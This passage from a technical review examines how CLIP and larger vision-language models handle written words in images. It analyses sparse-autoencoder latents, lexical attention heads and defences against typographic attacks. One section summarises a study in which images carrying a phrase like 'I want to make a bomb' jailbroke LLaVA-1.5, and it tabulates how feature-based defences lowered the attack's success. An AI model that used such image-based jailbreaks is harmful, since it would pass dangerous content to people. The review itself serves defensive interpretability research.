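| Gradient ratio, no dictionary | 0.654 | 0.403 | – | – |
| Clarity, separate encoders | 0.712 | 0.404 | 19.1 | 14.9 |
| Clarity, ordinary dictionary | 0.494 | 0.116 | – | – |

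With text attribution, the ordinary dictionary ranks heads as well as the one with separate encoders, and suppressing the heads selected with it gives a slightly larger gain. A ranking that uses gradients without any dictionary does better than both. Separate encoders have a clear advantage only for the Clarity Score. This matters in practice because the Clarity Score is the only one of these measures that doesn't need pictures with added text.

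The advantage does not seem to depend on the number of scoring pictures. The figures of 0.712 and 0.404 come from 50,000 pictures, but with 1,000 the separate encoders still reach 0.553 and 0.374.

The comparison does not show that the ordinary dictionary does worse on clarity because its latents are fused. To rank heads with an ordinary dictionary, the researchers had to assign each latent to the head that contributes most to it. That head typically supplied only 10% to 14% of the latent's strength, compared with 6% to 8% under an even spread, so the assignment is close to arbitrary. For example, a latent that responds only to dogs and has high clarity could draw on all 12 heads about equally. It would then raise the clarity of whichever head happened to contribute slightly more. Enough latents like this would ruin the ranking of heads even if no latents were fused.

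A fairer test of the argument would compare the latents directly. If ordinary dictionaries merge words with objects, more of their latents should respond to both a photograph of a dog and the written word "dog" than in dictionaries trained on separate heads.

### Choosing heads with random directions

Text attribution may work equally well with both dictionaries because it hardly depends on what the latents represent. A few months earlier, the same team had published a version without any trained dictionary. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* averages the nTAS over random directions in each head's output, using 1,024 directions per head in ViT-B/16. Finding the heads takes 1,280 pictures and less than a minute on one GPU.

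The baselines of the two papers differ, so the table compares average gains over the five models, in points.

| Directions used for the nTAS | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Edited ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 16.5 | 27.3 | 20.0 | 19.3 |
| Learned latents | 15.6 | 30.1 | 16.5 | 18.9 |

Random directions have about as high an average nTAS as learned ones. If text patches account for most of the variation in a head's output, almost any direction in that output will tend to have a high nTAS. The average then describes the head as a whole, and a high value does not mean that each of the head's latents represents a word or a kind of lettering.

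In the earlier paper, suppressing the selected heads also reduced how often CLIP ViT-H/14 chose the written word on Disentangling, from 53.3% to 17.2%. A few late heads therefore account for much of a written word's influence on CLIP's answer. This finding is well supported and does not depend on a dictionary.

### One head can carry both a word and its object

Liu and colleagues conclude that a latent that belongs to a single head tracks either the visual signal or the lexical one, "but never both". This conclusion follows only if each head carries one kind of signal, which they assume. If a head carries both, a single latent in that head can combine them.

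A head's 64-number output can carry different information along many directions. If one head represents depicted dogs along one direction and the written word "dog" along a perpendicular one, a latent whose encoder points halfway between them fires on both, even though its input comes from only one head.

The two signals could also merge before they reach the head. By the late layers of ViT-B/16, a patch token has passed through ten or more layers, so patches that contain the letters "dog" may share some directions with patches that show a dog. A head that copies such a direction to the class token would pass on the same signal in both cases, and no dictionary trained on that head's output could tell them apart.

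Attention heads in language models often have several functions. Kissane and colleagues examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small and found only 14 that might have a single function. One head both copied digits from earlier in the text and completed web addresses, and ablating it made the model worse at both.

*Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (Feucht, Krojer and colleagues, 2026) found heads that handle both words and objects in larger vision-language models. The researchers looked for the heads that Qwen3-VL-8B needs to transcribe a word in a picture. The model could no longer read when they replaced the output of the top 10% of heads with an average value. They then forced those heads to attend to other parts of a picture. The model output "bike" when the heads attended to the word "bike", and "feathers" when they attended to a bird's wing.

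These heads are in the language model that receives the image, not in an image encoder like CLIP's. A prompt can also redirect them. When the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B was asked about an animal, heads that normally attend to a subtitle attended to a mouse instead. A head can therefore be necessary for reading and still attend to depicted objects. CLIP's image encoder receives no prompt, so its heads may be more specialised. A similar test on CLIP would force its lexical heads to attend to patches that show an object, and check whether this moves the image embedding towards the object's name.

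### Weaker results in larger vision-language models

Liu and colleagues also tried their method on Gemma-3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. In these systems an image encoder passes its patch tokens to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. The researchers trained new transcoders for each encoder. Because these encoders often have no class token to shift attention to, the researchers set the output of the selected heads to zero for every token.

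The questions come from RIO-Bench, which *Read or Ignore?* (2025) introduced to test whether a model can read text in a picture when needed and ignore it otherwise. Liu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about objects, with misleading text at three levels of difficulty and 3,166 questions per level. Without the intervention, Gemma-3 12B answered 94.6% correctly when the pictures had no added text and 49.9% correctly with misleading text at the easy level. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after the intervention for one model of each family.

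| Model | No added text | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.0 | +2.4 | +1.1 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | +0.3 | +1.7 | +2.2 | +1.6 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 0.0 | +0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

The gains for Gemma-3 and Qwen3-VL are one to two and a half points, far smaller than in CLIP. For Gemma-3 12B, Liu and colleagues compared the selected heads with one random set of the same size. The two sets did equally well on the easy and medium questions, and the selected heads answered 28 more of the hard questions correctly. Liu and colleagues therefore do not claim that their selection beats a random one in these models.

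Much of the difference may arise because the language model can access all the patch tokens. In CLIP, a word can affect the answer only through the class token, so removing a few late heads can block its effect. In the larger models, the tokens for patches that contain letters go directly to the language model, and they keep much of the information added by earlier layers even when a few late heads are removed. Feucht and colleagues could decode meaningful words from Qwen3-VL's image tokens at the very start of its language model.

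InternVL3.5 has one of the clearest latents for lettering in the study. The latent's top images show typewriter keys, keyboard keys, engraved bottles and stamped metal, and the attribution falls on the characters. Yet suppressing the selected heads in the 8B model changed the number of correct answers by no more than three out of 3,166 at any level of difficulty.

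## Whether word latents respond to lettering, particular words or meaning

A latent that fires on the written word "dog" might detect lettering of any kind, the spelling d-o-g, or the meaning that the word shares with a picture of a dog. It is a fused latent only if it detects the shared meaning. A latent that fires on the written words "dog" and "puppy" but not on photographs of dogs also tracks meaning in a sense, but it is not fused.

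The best evidence on lettering and spelling comes from control tests that Liu and colleagues ran on their dictionaries for separate attention heads. The evidence on shared meaning is much weaker, because most studies of it compare pictures with captions rather than with words inside pictures.

### Scrambled letters and plain borders

The Text Attribution Score measures how much of a latent's input comes from patches with text. To find out what kind of marks produce a high score, Liu and colleagues filled the same strip beside each picture with real words, scrambled letters, a texture or a solid rectangle, or left it blank. They then ranked the heads by their average score in each condition.

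Scrambled letters and real words gave similar rankings of the heads, with a rank correlation of 0.978 in ViT-B/16 and 0.794 in ViT-H/14, so the letters evidently don't have to form a word. Scrambled letters were also at least as good at identifying the heads that cause errors. The correlation between a head's score and the accuracy CLIP regains without that head was 0.622 with scrambled letters and 0.569 with real words in ViT-B/16, and 0.385 and 0.350 in ViT-H/14.

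In ViT-H/14, strips without letters lowered the correlation with the heads' effects to 0.175 or less, so the larger model's ranking depends on lettering. In ViT-B/16, solid and blank strips still gave about 0.55, and the texture gave 0.37. The last two layers of ViT-B/16 have only 24 heads, so the difference between 0.55 and 0.57 means little. But a blank strip should have given a correlation near zero if the model's lexical heads responded only to writing, so some of them probably respond to borders in general.

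A high score in ViT-B/16 is therefore weak evidence that a latent detects letters. The attribution maps on unedited photographs, which have no added strip, are better evidence because they highlight the lettering on labels and plaques.

### Latents that prefer one word

In Liu and colleagues' test with 100 added words, 69% of the text-firing latents in a late layer of ViT-B/16 favoured a single word. Results were similar for ViT-H/14. For between 49% and 78% of the text-firing latents in its last six layers, the same word appeared on at least half of the latent's ten top images.

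Chance cannot explain this. For ten randomly chosen pictures, the probability that some word appears on five or more is about

$$100\times\binom{10}{5}\times 0.01^5\times 0.99^5 \approx 0.0000024$$

or roughly two in a million.

A latent's ten strongest responses show only what it responds to most. It could fire at 6.0 on the word "pot" and at 5.5 on all other lettering, and "pot" would still fill its top ten. It could also respond most strongly to some feature of the printed shape, such as a long word or a pair of tall letters. Testing it on similar words such as "pit" and "pots" would help show how exact the response is.

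The 69% could include fused latents too. A latent whose top ten images were six unrelated scenes with "dog" printed on them and four photographs of dogs with other words would pass the test because of the repeated word, whatever the other four images showed.

Latents for single words may also be hard to find again in a second dictionary. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained five dictionaries of 4,096 latents on SigLIP2, a model similar to CLIP, changing only the random seed. With latents matched as closely as possible, the average similarity between dictionaries was 0.16. It was 0.92 for the 512 latents with the highest average activation, which account for about 99% of total activation. The unstable remainder includes latents for sensible but rare concepts, such as yaks. A latent for a word that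 few pictures contain would probably be unstable too.

Heads are much more stable. When Liu and colleagues retrained their ViT-B/16 dictionaries with two other seeds, the rankings of heads by clarity agreed at 0.989 or higher.

### How a head can read any lettering while its latents prefer words

Scrambled letters are as good as words for ranking heads, but most text-firing latents prefer one word. These results are compatible because a head's attention weights determine which patches it copies from, and the vectors at those patches determine what it copies. A head can attend to letters because of their general form and still copy a different vector for "pot" than for "cauliflower". The attribution score measures where the input comes from, averaged over all of a head's latents, while the test with 100 words measures which content activates each latent most.

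A failed experiment supports this explanation. Liu and colleagues tried to detect text patches with an average lexical direction for each head, which gave an AUC of 0.37 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Probes based on individual latents reached 0.74 to 0.92. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to averaging, because latents for particular words largely cancel each other out.

If a head has $n$ word latents with perpendicular directions of length 1, the cosine between their average and any one of them is $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 25 words it is 0.2, so a probe along the average captures 4% of the squared length of each word's signal. If the 25 directions also shared a strong component for lettering in general, that component would survive the averaging and the probe should have worked. The probe's failure suggests that the shared component is weak in these heads, and that most of what they pass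 on differs from word to word.

The attention heads may also specialise. In ViT-B/16, head 7 of layer 10 picked out the word "cauliflower" on a neon sign beside a boar but missed "pot" on a sticker attached to a melon. Head 11 of layer 11 located "pot" accurately but covered only part of "cauliflower". Liu and colleagues interpret this as a division of labour in reading. The two pictures differ in both word and lettering style, so it is impossible to tell which of these the heads respond to differently.

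### Why repeated words mislead the Clarity Score

The Clarity Score compares the CLIP embeddings of a latent's top images, and word latents usually score low because those images show unrelated scenes. But CLIP's embeddings also encode written words, so images of two unrelated scenes have more similar embeddings when the same word appears in both. In the test with 100 words, clarity was higher for latents whose top images more often shared a word, with a correlation of 0.80 to 0.90.

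An invented example shows when this problem is worst. Suppose the depicted object supplies 50% of the squared length of each embedding, the written word supplies 30%, and the remaining 20% is unrelated to either. Each latent has ten top-activating images.

| Words added to the pictures | Clarity of object latent | Clarity of word latent | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A different word on each | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
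| The same word on all | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Five words at random | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 100 words at random | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.44 |

A single word raises both scores equally. With five words, the word latent's top ten images can all show its preferred word, while an object latent's pictures of dogs show a mixture of words, so the gap shrinks by almost half. With 100 words, the example assumes that only half of the word latent's top images show its preferred word, as in the weakest cases counted in the 69%.

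Liu and colleagues measured the damage by ranking heads on the same 2,500 pictures with different additions. The table gives the correlation between the clarity ranking and the heads' true effect on errors. The columns for DINOv2, an image model trained without any language, use that model to compare the same top images.

| Added to the pictures | B/16, CLIP | B/16, DINOv2 | H/14, CLIP | H/14, DINOv2 |
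| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.611 | 0.522 | 0.280 | 0.206 |
| One word | 0.479 | 0.590 | 0.135 | 0.230 |
| Five words | 0.166 | 0.592 | 0.000 | 0.284 |
| 100 words | 0.329 | 0.480 | 0.190 | 0.306 |
| Scrambled letters | 0.528 | 0.700 | 0.401 | 0.313 |
| Marks other than text | 0.610 | 0.555 | 0.251 | 0.177 |

Harm was greatest with five words in both models, as in the example. In ViT-H/14, one word did more harm than 100 words, which the example does not explain.

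Using DINOv2 fixes the score because DINOv2's training does not reward placing two pictures close together when they contain the same word. A repeated word adds only a small patch of similar shapes. The correlations stay positive in every condition, so the latents' top images were informative, and the problem was using CLIP to compare them.

CLIP does slightly better than DINOv2 on pictures without added text, so there is little reason to switch to DINOv2 unless the same words recur across images. This can happen in ordinary collections, for example when a latent responds to one photo agency's watermark. All its top images then contain the same name, and its clarity as measured with CLIP may be high enough for it to be mistaken for an object latent.

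### "Text" features that respond to captions

None of these tests shows whether a latent for the written word "dog" also fires on pictures of dogs. Several studies sort the units of vision-language models into visual, textual and shared ones, but they don't settle this either, because the text they use is captions or prompts rather than writing in pictures.

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, introduced the Modality Dominance Score for this purpose. For each feature $d$, meaning one coordinate of CLIP's final embedding, they compare its size on an image, $z_{\text{img}}$, with its size on the matching caption, $z_{\text{txt}}$, and average over about 10,000 pairs:

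$$R(d)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{|z^{(d)}_{\text{img},i}|}{|z^{(d)}_{\text{img},i}|+|z^{(d)}_{\text{txt},i}|}$$

Features that score more than one standard deviation above the mean count as vision-dominant, those more than one below it as language-dominant, and the rest as shared. The classes are therefore relative to the other features' scores. A feature that responds equally to images and captions scores 0.5, but it would count as language-dominant if the mean were 0.65 and the standard deviation 0.1.

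The reported class sizes are also hard to reconcile with this rule. In an experiment on ViT-H/14, Yan and colleagues deleted 426 vision-dominant, 554 language-dominant or 44 shared features, which add up to all 1,024 numbers in the embedding. The rule would produce those counts only if 96% of the features lay at least one standard deviation from the mean. The counts also conflict with the paper's description elsewhere of the shared features as the majority. The deletions had modest effects. Deleting the vision-dominant features lowered image classification accuracy from 77.6% to 75.0%, compared with 75.7% after deleting the same number at random.

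The examples of language-dominant features have little to do with spelling. One responds to captions about couples hugging and cuddling, and another to strong emotion expressed through exclamation marks and words such as "terrifying".

One of Yan and colleagues' experiments comes closer to testing rendered text. They took harmless-looking pictures "injected" with a phrase such as "I want to make a bomb". These pictures made the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 give harmful answers in 73.3% of attempts. As a defence, they altered each picture to move selected features of its embedding closer to those of a harmless picture with a friendly phrase such as "peace and love". This lowered the attack's success rate.

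| Features brought closer to the harmless picture | Attack success |
| --- | --- |
| None | 73.3% |
| Vision-dominant | 62.7% |
| Random selection | 54.3% |
| Shared | 35.4% |
| Language-dominant | 24.9% |

If the phrase were visible in the picture, this would suggest that written words and captions share some features. But "injected" could also mean that an attacker changed the pixels imperceptibly until the picture's embedding resembled that of the phrase, with no letters to read. Even if the letters were visible, the result would not show whether the features distinguish written words from objects, because no picture in the comparison shows a bomb. Features that fuse the two should matter as much for a depicted bomb as for the written phrase.

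The same difficulty arises inside larger models. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, examined 5,000 latents of a dictionary for LLaVA-NeXT and labelled 2,291 textual, 470 visual and 132 multimodal. A latent counts as textual if its best description comes from the words of a question and its answer, so one that fires on image patches containing the letters on a stop sign would count as visual. The multimodal count depends on how similar the descriptions of a latent's top images and top text must be, and it falls from 223 to 23 as the required similarity rises from 0.7 to 0.9.

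### Silent latents with a shared direction

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained dictionaries on image and caption embeddings together, for CLIP and three other models. Nearly all the activation came from latents that fired almost exclusively on images or almost exclusively on captions. But many latents had directions that barely distinguished image embeddings from caption embeddings, so those directions could represent a meaning common to both.

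They explain this by the cut-off that makes a dictionary sparse. Suppose a latent's direction represents dogs, and the encoder gives the latent a value of 0.50 on a photograph of a dog and 0.40 on the caption "a dog". If a latent needs 0.45 to be among the $k$ largest, this latent fires on the photograph but not on the caption, although both inputs contain its direction.

A latent that fires on the rendered word "dog" but not on the animal would look like a word latent in the five-image comparison, even if its direction were close to CLIP's direction for depicted dogs. It therefore helps to compare directions as well as activations.

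Papadimitriou and colleagues' Bridge Score measures how strongly pairs of latents are related across images and captions. For each image and its caption, it multiplies one latent's activation on the image by the other's activation on the caption. It then averages these products and multiplies the result by the cosine between the two latents' directions. To adapt it, a researcher could replace each caption with a picture of the object's written name. A high score for a word latent and an object latent would mean that CLIP relates the word to the object even though they have separate latents.

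### Sparse CLIP and the "dog" feature

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained a new CLIP model whose own embedding is sparse, so it needs no separate dictionary. They enlarged the embedding of a ViT-L/14 model 72-fold, to 55,296 features, and set negative values to zero. The sparser of their two large models has about 0.5% of its features active at a time and reaches 77.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 78.0% for an ordinary model trained on the same data.

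Most of these features respond to both images and captions, unlike the latents that Papadimitriou and colleagues found. The training loss helps explain why. When no value can be negative, two embeddings with no active features in common have a cosine of zero, so a photograph and its caption must share features to match.

This lets Qin and colleagues name features with words. They ran a vocabulary of 98,619 words through the text encoder, noted which words activated each feature most, and compared these with the feature's top images from a sample of 80,000. For the "dog" and "cat" features, the top images include realistic photographs, abstract logos and "OCR text" (pictures of writing). This mix is the most direct hint of fused units in any of these caption studies.

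However, the match between caption words and photographs does not prove fusion. The table shows three hypothetical features that would all be named "dog" and counted as shared between images and captions.

| Feature | Caption "dog" | Photograph of a dog | Picture of the word "dog" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depicted dogs | 5.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Written "dog" | 5.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| Fused | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |

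The caption activates all three features because training matches it with photographs of dogs and with pictures that have "dog" written on them. Only the last two columns, which involve no caption, distinguish the features.

The pictures of writing among the top images provide some of this missing evidence. But Qin and colleagues chose the examples to illustrate their method, and web pictures with "dog" in large letters often also show a dog or a paw print. The five-image comparison would be a better test, with "puppy" and "dig" added because a feature could respond both to photographs of dogs and to anything spelled like "dog".

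Names taken from captions can also fail to fit the images. The words that most strongly activate one feature concern conjunctivitis, an inflammation of the eye, but some of its top images show eye make-up. The "British" feature responds mostly to city names among the words, and to currency, buildings and food among the images.

Any result from testing the "dog" feature would apply to a model trained to be sparse from the start. Qin and colleagues caution that such findings do not carry over directly to ordinary CLIP, where a dictionary has to recover its latents from an embedding that was not trained to keep them separate.

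## How dictionary size could change the split

A dictionary with more latents has room for separate latents for dogs and for the written word "dog". But the extra latents may instead represent other things, such as dog breeds or brand names, while a single latent still responds to both dogs and the word. Joseph et al., Dreyer et al. and Liu et al. each looked for text latents at a single expansion factor or dictionary size. Two other studies of CLIP varied the size but didn't test whether latents respond to written words, objects or both. The effect of size on the split therefore hasn't been measured, and for now the best guide is how dictionaries divide other concepts as they grow.

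### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, one latent in a small dictionary becomes two or more in a larger one. *A is for Absorption* (2024) credits this observation to earlier studies of SAEs and measures splitting in Gemma Scope, a collection of dictionaries for a Google language model. It counts a letter as split if a classifier using two latents recognises words that begin with that letter much better than a classifier using one. "L" was split, but "N" was not. Splitting was more common in sparser dictionaries.

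Absorption, which is less obvious, occurs when a general latent fails to fire on cases that a more specific latent covers. A latent for words beginning with "L" might fire on most such words but not on "lion", because the latent for "lion" already supplies the "L" direction. *A is for Absorption* found more absorption in wider and sparser dictionaries.

Training for sparsity encourages absorption for the same reason that it can merge a word with its object. If a picture of the word "Canon" activates one direction for lettering and another for that word, a single latent that points between the two can replace two active latents. Training then favors a lettering latent that does not fire on "Canon" but still fires on other words. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) demonstrates the effect on artificial data with general and specific features. In an ordinary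 SAE with 20 latents, the latents for general features did not fire when the latents for their specific features did.

Absorption could make a dictionary look better separated than it is. Suppose a small dictionary has a fused latent that activates on both dogs and the written word "dog", and a larger dictionary adds a latent for the word. If the new latent's direction includes the meaning shared by the word and the animal, the old latent can stop activating on the word. The five-image comparison would then show one object latent and one word latent, even though both directions still contain the shared meaning. The cosine between the two directions would reveal the overlap. For example, it would be 0.5 if the shared meaning supplied half the squared length of each direction and the remaining parts were perpendicular to each other.

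### When a second latent pays

Let $o$ be the direction for a depicted object and $w$ the direction for its written name, both of length 1, with cosine $c$ between them. (The average activation should come off first, since the SAE's bias can supply it.) A shared latent midway between them has a cosine of $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ with each. On a picture of either one alone, it leaves a squared error of

$$1-\frac{1+c}{2}=\frac{1-c}{2}$$

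The error is 0.1 at $c = 0.8$ and 0.4 at $c = 0.2$. Separate latents would remove this error, so they would reduce it by four times as much at $c = 0.2$.

Frequency matters as well. If the object appears alone at a rate $p_o$ and the word alone at a rate $p_w$, the best shared direction leans towards the more common of the two. The error it leaves, and so the most that a second latent can save, is

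$$E=\tfrac12\left[p_o+p_w-\sqrt{(p_o-p_w)^2+4\,p_o\,p_w\,c^2}\,\right]$$

The table gives this saving per million training pictures, with 1,000 photographs of the object among them.

| Pictures of the word alone | Saving at c = 0.8 | Saving at c = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| 100 | 34 | 96 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 9.6 |

With only ten pictures of the word, the shared latent's direction is almost exactly the object's. The latent would still respond to the word up to about $c$ times as strongly as to the object. At $c = 0.8$, it would look like a fused latent for both, and adding a second latent would barely reduce the loss.

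Pictures that show the word and the object together favour one latent. Let their rate be $p_b$ and their activation $o+w$. The midway latent rebuilds that sum exactly, whereas separate latents need two active units. If an extra active latent costs $\kappa$, separate latents win when

$$(p_o+p_w)\,\frac{1-c}{2}>\kappa\,p_b$$

Under Top-K, $\kappa$ is roughly the error from dropping the weakest latent that would otherwise have stayed. If $\kappa = 0.2$ and $c = 0.2$, merging is better only when joint pictures are more than twice as common as the separate ones combined. If $c$ rises to $0.8$, merging is better once joint pictures are half as common as the separate ones combined.

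A larger dictionary can avoid the trade-off by learning separate latents for the object alone, the word alone and the two together. Each picture then needs only one active latent. The joint latent gets exactly twice as much input from the pair as from either part alone, so it can learn a threshold that keeps it inactive when only one part is present. A picture of a bag of dog food might then activate neither the word latent nor the object latent, even though the dictionary contains both.

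### Where the extra latents may go

A separate latent for the written word "dog" also takes a place in the dictionary that another latent could fill. Suppose a small dictionary has a latent for all lettering, which captures half the squared length of each word's activation, and a fused latent for dogs, which captures another 4% when the word is "dog". The table compares four latents that could be added, using invented frequencies.

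| New latent | Pictures per million | Error saved per picture | Total saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One photo agency's watermark | 2,000 | 0.50 | 1,000 |
| Golden retrievers | 1,000 | 0.30 | 300 |
| The written word "sale" | 200 | 0.50 | 100 |
| The written word "dog" | 10 | 0.46 | 4.6 |

With room for three more latents, the best choice is the latents in the first three rows. The dictionary gains two word latents, but the fused latent for dogs still responds to the written word "dog". Anyone who counted only word latents would conclude that the larger dictionary separates words from objects better. This order is only a rough guide, because training doesn't add latents strictly in order of savings, but latents for common watermarks should generally come before those for animal names.

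Breed latents could also make the fused dog latent look like a word latent. If they activate in its place on most dog photographs, it will activate only on drawings, unusual dogs and the written word "dog".

### Width, sparsity and the monosemanticity score

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* varied the size of CLIP dictionaries from 1 to 64 times the length of the activation vector. Its MonoSemanticity score measures how similar the pictures that activate a latent are. If $\tilde a_n$ is the latent's activation on picture $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity of two pictures' embeddings, then

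$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m}$$

The embeddings come from DINOv2, the image model trained without language. Unlike the Clarity Score, this score uses every test picture and gives more weight to those that activate the latent strongly.

To check the score against human judgement, the researchers showed people the 16 top pictures for each of two units and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". They asked 71 people a total of 1,000 such questions and collected three answers to each. The majority agreed with the score 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 57% when the two units' scores were within 0.1 of each other and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

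The table shows results for CLIP's final image embedding, from the paper's nested dictionaries with about 20 active latents per picture.

| Latents | Mean score | Best score | Variance explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 768 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 66.8% |
| 1,536 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 71.6% |
| 3,072 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 74.1% |
| 6,144 | 0.22 | 0.93 | 76.0% |
| 12,288 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 77.6% |
| 49,152 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 78.2% |

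The mean score peaks at 3,072 latents and then falls, although the number of high-scoring latents keeps growing. The best score reaches 1.00 at 49,152 latents, but a latent that fires on only two test pictures can get that score if they are duplicates, because its score is the similarity of that one pair. The worst score falls from 0.01 in the smallest dictionary to −0.12 in the largest, which would be expected if some latents fire on a few unlike pictures.

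Sparsity had a larger effect on the mean, which was 0.37 with one active latent per picture and 0.07 with 50. The variance explained rose from 31.3% to 74.9%. (The table of these results lists the dictionary size as 12,288 latents, but the row for 20 active latents matches the 768-latent dictionary.) One active latent is a poor choice for studying typographic attacks, because a picture of a cat with a "dog" note could activate a latent for the cat or for the word, but not both.

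During training, these dictionaries keep the largest activations across a whole batch of pictures. At test time, each latent has its own fixed threshold, so writing "dog" on a cat picture can't push a cat latent to zero just by activating other latents, as it can with ordinary Top-K.

### How the score treats a word latent

Like the Clarity Score, this score penalises word latents. The table assumes a similarity of 0.70 between any two dog photographs and 0.02 between any other pair of pictures. The fused latent fires 70% as strongly on the writing as on dogs.

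| Latent | Pictures that activate it | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object latent | 50 dog photographs | 0.70 |
| Word latent | 50 unrelated scenes with "dog" | 0.02 |
| Fused latent | 50 dog photographs, 2 scenes with "dog" | 0.66 |
| Fused latent | 50 dog photographs, 50 scenes with "dog" | 0.25 |

On a collection with little writing, such as ImageNet, the fused latent scores almost as well as the object latent. If a larger dictionary split the fused latent perfectly, the two new latents would have a mean score of 0.36, well below the fused latent's 0.66. Successful splits could therefore explain part of the fall in mean score in the wider dictionaries, or the fall could come entirely from latents with no clear meaning.

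The paper also reports scores computed with a CLIP model in place of DINOv2. The values are not comparable, because even the original coordinates score about 0.48 with CLIP, compared with 0.01 with DINOv2. But the rankings might help find word latents. Liu and colleagues found that CLIP gives pictures higher similarity scores when they contain the same word, which has little effect on DINOv2's scores. A latent that ranks much higher with CLIP than with DINOv2 would be worth testing on rendered words, though it could also represent an idea that CLIP recognises across different styles of picture.

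### Nested dictionaries

The nested design, called a Matryoshka SAE after the Russian dolls, is partly a response to absorption. In the version used in the size comparison, the first 6.25% of the latents must reconstruct the activation by themselves, then the first 18.75%, the first 43.75% and finally all of them. If a lettering latent in the first group didn't activate on "Canon", the error would rise, because the first reconstruction doesn't include a "Canon" latent from the last group.

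The groups seem to run from general to specific. In such a dictionary trained on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, latents in the last group responded on average to species more closely related to each other than latents in the first group did, and the mean MonoSemanticity score rose from 0.06 to 0.24. If lettering works the same way, early groups should contain latents for writing in general, and later groups should contain latents for particular words. A fused latent for dogs could be in an early group and still fire on both the word and the animal, even when later groups have separate latents for each.

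In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) nest the active latents instead. The SAE must reconstruct each picture's embedding from the 64 largest activations, then from the 128 largest, and so on up to the full dictionary. No latent belongs permanently to a general or specific group, so the argument about the "Canon" latent doesn't directly apply.

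Researchers trained dictionaries of 6,144, 12,288 and 24,576 latents on ViT-L/14 embeddings of captioned web images. To count recognisable concepts, they compared each latent's direction with CLIP's text vectors for a list of common words and kept only strong, distinctive matches. The version that puts more weight on the sparser reconstructions had 140, 132 and 121 such concepts, from the smallest dictionary to the largest. An ordinary Top-K dictionary, limited to 64 active latents per image, had 238, 232 and 238.

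Using four times as many latents did not increase the number of named concepts. We can't infer much about words and objects from this, because the count seems to include only one latent per name. If a latent for "dog" split into a word latent and an object latent, both might match the text vector for "dog", and the count would stay the same.

The nested dictionaries also have far more latents active on each image. In the smallest one, about 17% of the latents, or roughly 1,050, were active on an average ImageNet picture. When so many are active, a latent could easily fire weakly on both a picture of a dog and the written word "dog" without representing either. The five-image comparison would therefore need a minimum activation for counting a latent as fused.

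### Latents that never fire

Some latents in a dictionary may be dead, meaning they never activate, so its nominal size can be misleading. In *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, Daujotas (2024) trained a dictionary of 163,840 latents on 1.4 million ImageNet embeddings from ViT-bigG/14. Only about 58,000 of them, or 35%, fired on any picture in the dataset. This dictionary has more than three times as many latents as the one Joseph and colleagues used, but its live latents number only slightly more than that dictionary's total of 49,152.

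Some of the live latents represented text. Daujotas amplified individual latents in an embedding and had an image generator draw the result. Amplifying some latents, including those for text and fine compression artefacts, barely changed the picture. The generator may have been bad at drawing letters, so this is weak evidence about what those latents do inside CLIP.

Dead latents can multiply as a dictionary grows. Zaigrajew and colleagues counted them on the training pictures:

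| Dictionary | 6,144 latents | 12,288 latents | 24,576 latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-K, limit of 64 | 335 | 2,079 | 9,347 |
| Nested, more weight on sparse reconstructions | 4 | 124 | 142 |

Doubling the Top-K dictionary from 12,288 to 24,576 latents added only about 5,000 live ones. On ImageNet, the same table lists no dead latents for the smallest Top-K dictionary, but about 300 active per picture. The researchers apparently dropped the usual limit of 64 active latents for that test, which would have let latents outside the top 64 fire.

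A latent for a rare word is especially easy to mistake for a dead one. For example, a latent that responds only to the written word "meerkat" won't activate on any image collection that lacks the word. A study of word latents should therefore run the dictionary on images of the words it plans to test before counting live latents.

### Latents from different training runs

Two dictionaries of the same size can also divide words and objects differently, because training starts from random values. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that only the most active latents of their SigLIP2 dictionaries reappeared reliably across random seeds. Latents matched by direction can still activate on different inputs.

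In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether matched latents from dictionaries trained with different seeds have the same effect on an image encoder's output. Li removed a latent from one layer of the encoder, then separately removed its closest match in the other dictionary. A pair passed if the squared size of the difference between the two effects was at most 25% of the squared size of the first effect. In three settings with 2,560 pairs each, between 12% and 70% of pairs passed. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches. The encoders were DINOv2 and SigLIP rather than CLIP, and the dictionaries were trained on only 4,000 pictures, so the rates for CLIP could be quite different.

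Even a pair that passes might disagree about words and objects. Li's cheaper version of the test compares what the two latents add at the layer itself:

$$\epsilon = 1+r^2-2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

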